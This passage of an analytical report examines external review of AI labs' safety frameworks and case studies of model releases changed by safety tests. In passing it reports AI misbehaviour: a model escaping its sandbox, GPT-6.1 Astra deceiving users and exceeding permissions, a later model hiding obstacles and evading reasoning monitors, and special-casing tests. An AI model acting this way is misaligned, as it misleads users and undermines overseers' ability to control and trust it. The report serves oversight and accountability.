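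The dismissed employees' criticism of the pilots doesn't settle whether their dismissals were fair. A company can reasonably have rules about confidential information, and people who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Outsiders can't say which side is right without knowing what the employees shared and what permission they had. Either way, staff who see colleagues lose their jobs over an outside safety project may answer an assessor's questions and volunteer nothing more, even if the assessor hasn't thought to ask about the most important finding.

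### What Anthropic allows outsiders to check

Anthropic made the original pledge to embed evaluators in September, but it does not seem to have published terms as detailed as those for Apollo and Transluce, so it is hard to say how far its programme has got. It did let METR read the unredacted August Risk Report and recalculate how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. This checked the company's argument without requiring anyone to work inside the company.

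Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are this serious, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. The Trust can also request a public or private review when neither condition applies.

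Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on working with AI companies, since those who depend entirely on that work might hesitate to criticise a client.

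The reviewers get everything in the report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then, and public criticism could arrive 37 days after the board received it. Anthropic would like to move towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not committed to this. Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

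Roughly once a year, and not in response to any particular finding, Anthropic also commissions an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy does not give the Trust a say in choosing the reviewer or promise that Anthropic will publish the result. The reviewer could check, for instance, whether the board received its quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy. Since the review covers procedure and not outcomes, Anthropic could make a bad decision and still pass if it followed the required steps. Still, OpenAI's four pilots lack this kind of check. As thezvi points out, none of them examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

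Anthropic describes external review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Others are trying to create them. AVERI, which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research. If auditors stated which level they had reached, readers could more easily distinguish a brief test from a deep investigation.

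### Scoring the frameworks on paper

Outsiders without access can read what companies publish. The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues used published material to score twelve companies against weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor had already promised to take.

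The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and they can change the result considerably. Suppose a company scores 75 per cent on governance and 20 per cent on each of the other three groups. Its overall score would be about 34 per cent with equal weights, but 42 per cent if governance counted for 40 per cent of the total and the others for 20 per cent each. The group scores are therefore more informative than the ranking.

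The gap was widest in governance, where the median company scored 20 per cent and the best practices from all twelve combined would have scored 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which would normally check management's work from inside. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. A safety specialist challenging an executive would find little in such a document to rely on.

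Vague wording also gives the company a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although according to the study it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to "consider" a pause keeps that promise by thinking about one. The law could therefore discourage companies from writing down the specific commitments that outside reviewers could check most easily.

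Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company's practice can also be better or worse than its documents. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts came from new monitoring practices, so someone reading only its published Preparedness Framework would have missed it. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies, and a few months later its models began breaking into other companies' systems during tests that Anthropic had set up badly.

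## Releases that test findings changed

Anthropic and OpenAI changed at least six releases between February 2025 and September 2026 because of what their tests found or could not rule out.

| Model | Finding | Who found it | Notice before launch | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Possible help with biological weapons | Anthropic's safety staff | A few days | Chief executive | Launch about 10 days late |
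| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Serious help with biological weapons could not be ruled out | Anthropic's testers | Three months' warning from the previous model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger filters and security |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Serious help with biological weapons could not be ruled out | OpenAI's testers | Public forecast a month earlier | OpenAI's leadership | Stronger monitoring and filters |
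| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Thousands of unknown software flaws | Anthropic's testers | Unclear | Anthropic | Access for selected organisations only |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Possible, later confirmed, Critical cyber ability | OpenAI's testers | 27 days | OpenAI's leadership | Internal work paused, cyber abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | More deception and overstepping than its predecessor | OpenAI's researchers | Days or weeks | OpenAI | Launch cancelled |

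### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when a controlled trial suggested that the model could help people make biological weapons. Senior safety staff told Dario Amodei, the chief executive, in a Slack message. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, members of the Frontier Red Team, who were at a security conference in California, took over a hotel room and ran more tests with outside biosecurity consultants while Amodei joined by video.

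The staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, which would have kept the launch on schedule. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it about 10 days late. Amodei called the delay "painful". Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

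Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two trials whose results left plenty of room for doubt. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of the model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans.

| Participants | Average score without the model | Average score with the model | Ratio |
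|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited outside Anthropic | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |

Anthropic had worked out that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result of 2.1 was below 2.8, but the scores varied a lot. For the outside participants, Anthropic reported a range of plus or minus 21 points with the model and 9 without it. If the true averages were 60 and 21 per cent, both well within those ranges, the ratio would be 2.9. One employee who used the model scored 91 per cent.

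Another test was just as inconclusive. Working by itself, the model scored 69.7 per cent on 13 virology tasks. A score below 50 per cent would have counted as evidence that the model didn't need ASL-3, the stronger set of protections, and a score above 80 per cent as evidence that it did.

Anthropic had tested six versions of the model during training, but the alarm came only days before launch. Some versions did better in biology and others in hacking or working alone, so the testers reported the highest score any version had reached. They checked that the final version's scores on automated tests were in line with those of the version used in trials with people, but did not repeat those trials on the final version.

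Anthropic's Frontier Red Team normally writes a report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team criticises it once. This time the two teams went through several rounds because the first results were complicated. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided to keep the model under ASL-2, which requires weaker protections than ASL-3. Anthropic also sped up its work on filters and monitoring, and warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3.

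The finding quickly reached the person who could delay the launch, and he gave the testers more time than they had asked for. The press account mentions outside consultants in the hotel room but no policy staff. Policy staff may not have been needed yet, since Anthropic was only deciding whether to do more tests.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's warning about the next model came true on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. In internal tests, the model had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo (2025) that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make such weapons.

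People who used Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial scored about 2.5 times as high as those who did not. This was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger, so it applied the protections without deciding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. The protections included filters that check questions and answers about dangerous weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because a model's files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give staff a better chance of noticing.

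Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. Its ratio in the trial was about 1.7, and it stayed under ASL-2. The two models also had the same managers and competitors, so their different test results are the most obvious reason they were protected differently. But a company might guard its most valuable model more closely against theft whatever the tests showed, so the comparison is better evidence that test results led to the filters than that they led to the security controls.

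OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run programs for its user. The company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added automated monitors for conversations about biology and could suspend accounts for misuse.

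OpenAI had said in June that it expected its coming models to reach this level, so the decision depended on a forecast as well as on tests of the agent. Planning from a forecast helps developers have safeguards ready in time, but it also makes those safeguards harder to attribute to a particular finding. OpenAI might well have added the same monitors if the agent had done slightly worse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

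On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. The Next Web reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws during internal tests, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. In another test, an early version escaped from its sandbox and accessed the internet without permission. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

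Anthropic had reason to expect some improvement, since its red team had seen its models' hacking scores rise sharply between 2024 and 2025. The size of the jump was probably harder to foresee. Anthropic says it had not trained Mythos specifically for this work, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. The developers therefore seem to have known that the ability was coming, but not precisely when.

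UK AISI's tests supported the claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The model carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But even one success proves that the model can complete such an attack, at least against that network.

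The independent result is useful because Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its models are exceptionally capable. It does not show why Anthropic restricted access. A very large model can be expensive to run for millions of customers, so a company might also start with a small group to limit costs. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had planned to launch this version publicly and then dropped the plan.

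How long such a restriction needs to last depends partly on how many flaws are left to find. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos describes an optimistic possibility, that the supply of flaws is huge but finite and people can find and fix them, and a pessimistic one, that each new model will find kinds of flaws nobody had imagined. A few months of restricted access could solve much of the problem in the first case, but in the second, defenders would need a head start with every new model.

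Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards nine weeks after the announcement, before it knew which was right.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

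Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the rating meant Astra could, given the right tools, work out attacks on secure systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities.

OpenAI had 27 days between its first determination and the start of the release, much longer than Anthropic had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The internal pause followed directly from the finding, since it covered Astra by name and took effect before anyone outside OpenAI had the model. The finding's effect on the release is less certain. The limits on hacking requests match the finding closely, but OpenAI might have imposed some of them anyway after the Hugging Face incident. It is also unclear whether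 OpenAI would have released Astra in August without the finding.

The decision also depended on which version of OpenAI's rules applied. A Critical rating would probably have been much harder to reconcile with the 2023 framework, which limited released models to "medium". This comparison is rough because OpenAI has since changed the definitions of the levels.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers not only hacking but also whether Astra obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about programming work, and whether it communicates with other agents when it should not. UK AISI and Apollo Research also tested Astra's alignment. These results gave OpenAI a baseline for the next version of Astra, which did worse in two similar areas.

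### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had abandoned the launch after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two areas since GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. For example, such a model might tell a user it has checked every figure in a report when it has checked only half, or send the report to an outside website because that makes the work easier.

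These are behaviours, not capabilities. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a launch because of how a model acts, but it does not establish that OpenAI would cancel one because of a dangerous new ability. The reported reasons for the cancellation didn't include any of the capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain instead said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

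The behaviour was nevertheless connected to greater ability. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs alone and showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. A model that gives up easily will rarely get far enough to exceed its permissions, so testers who find that a model has become much more persistent have good reason to also look for new kinds of overstepping.

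Accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled or delayed the model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay, and so did OpenAI in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to use its base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI also intended to find the cause of the problems and reward better behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

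The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

It is less clear how far OpenAI had fixed the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means misleading users about obstacles the model met. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

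GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. Without scores for both models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reduced the problem enough or decided to tolerate more of it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi argues, plausibly, that if tests become more misleading over time, similar scores mean the problem is getting worse.

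### GPT-4o in 2024

GPT-4o's launch date seems to have determined how long its safety tests lasted. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to launch the model in May. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners on its safety process, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

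OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, about three months after the launch. It rated the model no higher than "medium" in any area, and the framework of the time allowed release at that level, so there is no sign that the short tests let a highly dangerous ability through. But a week leaves very little time to follow up a strange result. Anthropic needed almost a week just to investigate its alarm about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the ordinary tests.

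This was an early use of a framework that OpenAI had published months before, and the company has since changed its rules and much of its safety staff. Its 2026 decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was the opposite, though the launch was just as close. The two cases are at least a reason not to assume that a company handles every deadline the same way.

### Did the findings cause the changes?

The record depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Suppose a company has 20 worrying findings and changes a release because of five of them. If it publishes all five but only one of the other 15, then five of the six published findings (83 per cent) changed a release, although the true share is 25 per cent. The GPT-4o case became public because employees talked to reporters, and there may be similar cases in which nobody talked.

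A company also has reasons to publicise caution. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes a team that burnishes the company's reputation for safety as well as testing its models. Amodei himself told an interviewer how he had refused to rush the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bloomberg Businessweek notes that sceptics wonder whether talk of danger is meant to make AI models appear more powerful than they are. The accounts may still be true, but details that only the company can confirm deserve less weight.

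The record can also understate the effect of testing, because reporters rarely write about small corrections. Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that when the model failed to solve a programming task, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the answer the tests expected. User testing had missed this behavior because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training records, and Anthropic partly corrected it before launch. OpenAI likewise adjusted which requests GPT-6.2 Astra refuses after seeing that the model had become easier to jailbreak. These changes were probably cheaper and less controversial than a delay, so they are weaker evidence of whether a company will act on test findings when doing so would seriously hurt its business.

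Political pressure makes the GPT-6.1 case harder to interpret. OpenAI announced its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue agents that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had also just paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, though it said this involved a different model. Under such pressure, a company might hold back a model with moderate problems that it would otherwise have released.

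Even so, the company gave specific, unflattering reasons when it could have been vague. If it had wanted only to look careful, it could have announced a short delay for extra tests without saying that its model deceived people. The findings were probably necessary for the cancellation, but it is much harder to say whether they would have been enough without the political pressure.

Nobody can know what would have happened without the reviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned out to be less dangerous than its testers had feared, so releasing the same model 10 days earlier might have done no harm. The delay was not necessarily a mistake, because the testers did not know this when they asked for more time. With Claude Opus 4, the filters may have stopped somebody from making a weapon, or nobody may have tried.

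The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably the best evidence that a finding changed a launch. The alarm came before the planned launch date, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to ignore it, and the delay lasted about as long as the extra tests. Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that test results changed the safeguards, because Anthropic released another model on the same day with lower scores and weaker protections. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is nearly as convincing, but it concerns behaviour and has the political complication.

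The other three cases are weaker evidence. The restrictions on Mythos and GPT-6 Astra fit the findings well, but outsiders don't know what either company would have released without those findings. OpenAI had forecast ChatGPT agent's rating before the launch, so the findings about the agent itself may have changed very little.

Later decisions are even harder to connect with particular tests. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. He described the delays as costly. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Neither report names the models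 or the findings.

Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier. A newly listed company has good reason not to announce costly delays, which makes the safety explanation more believable. But without a named model and a dated result, outsiders cannot check how the decision came about.

Exame summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risks. Outsiders would also have no delayed or cancelled launch from which to infer a finding.
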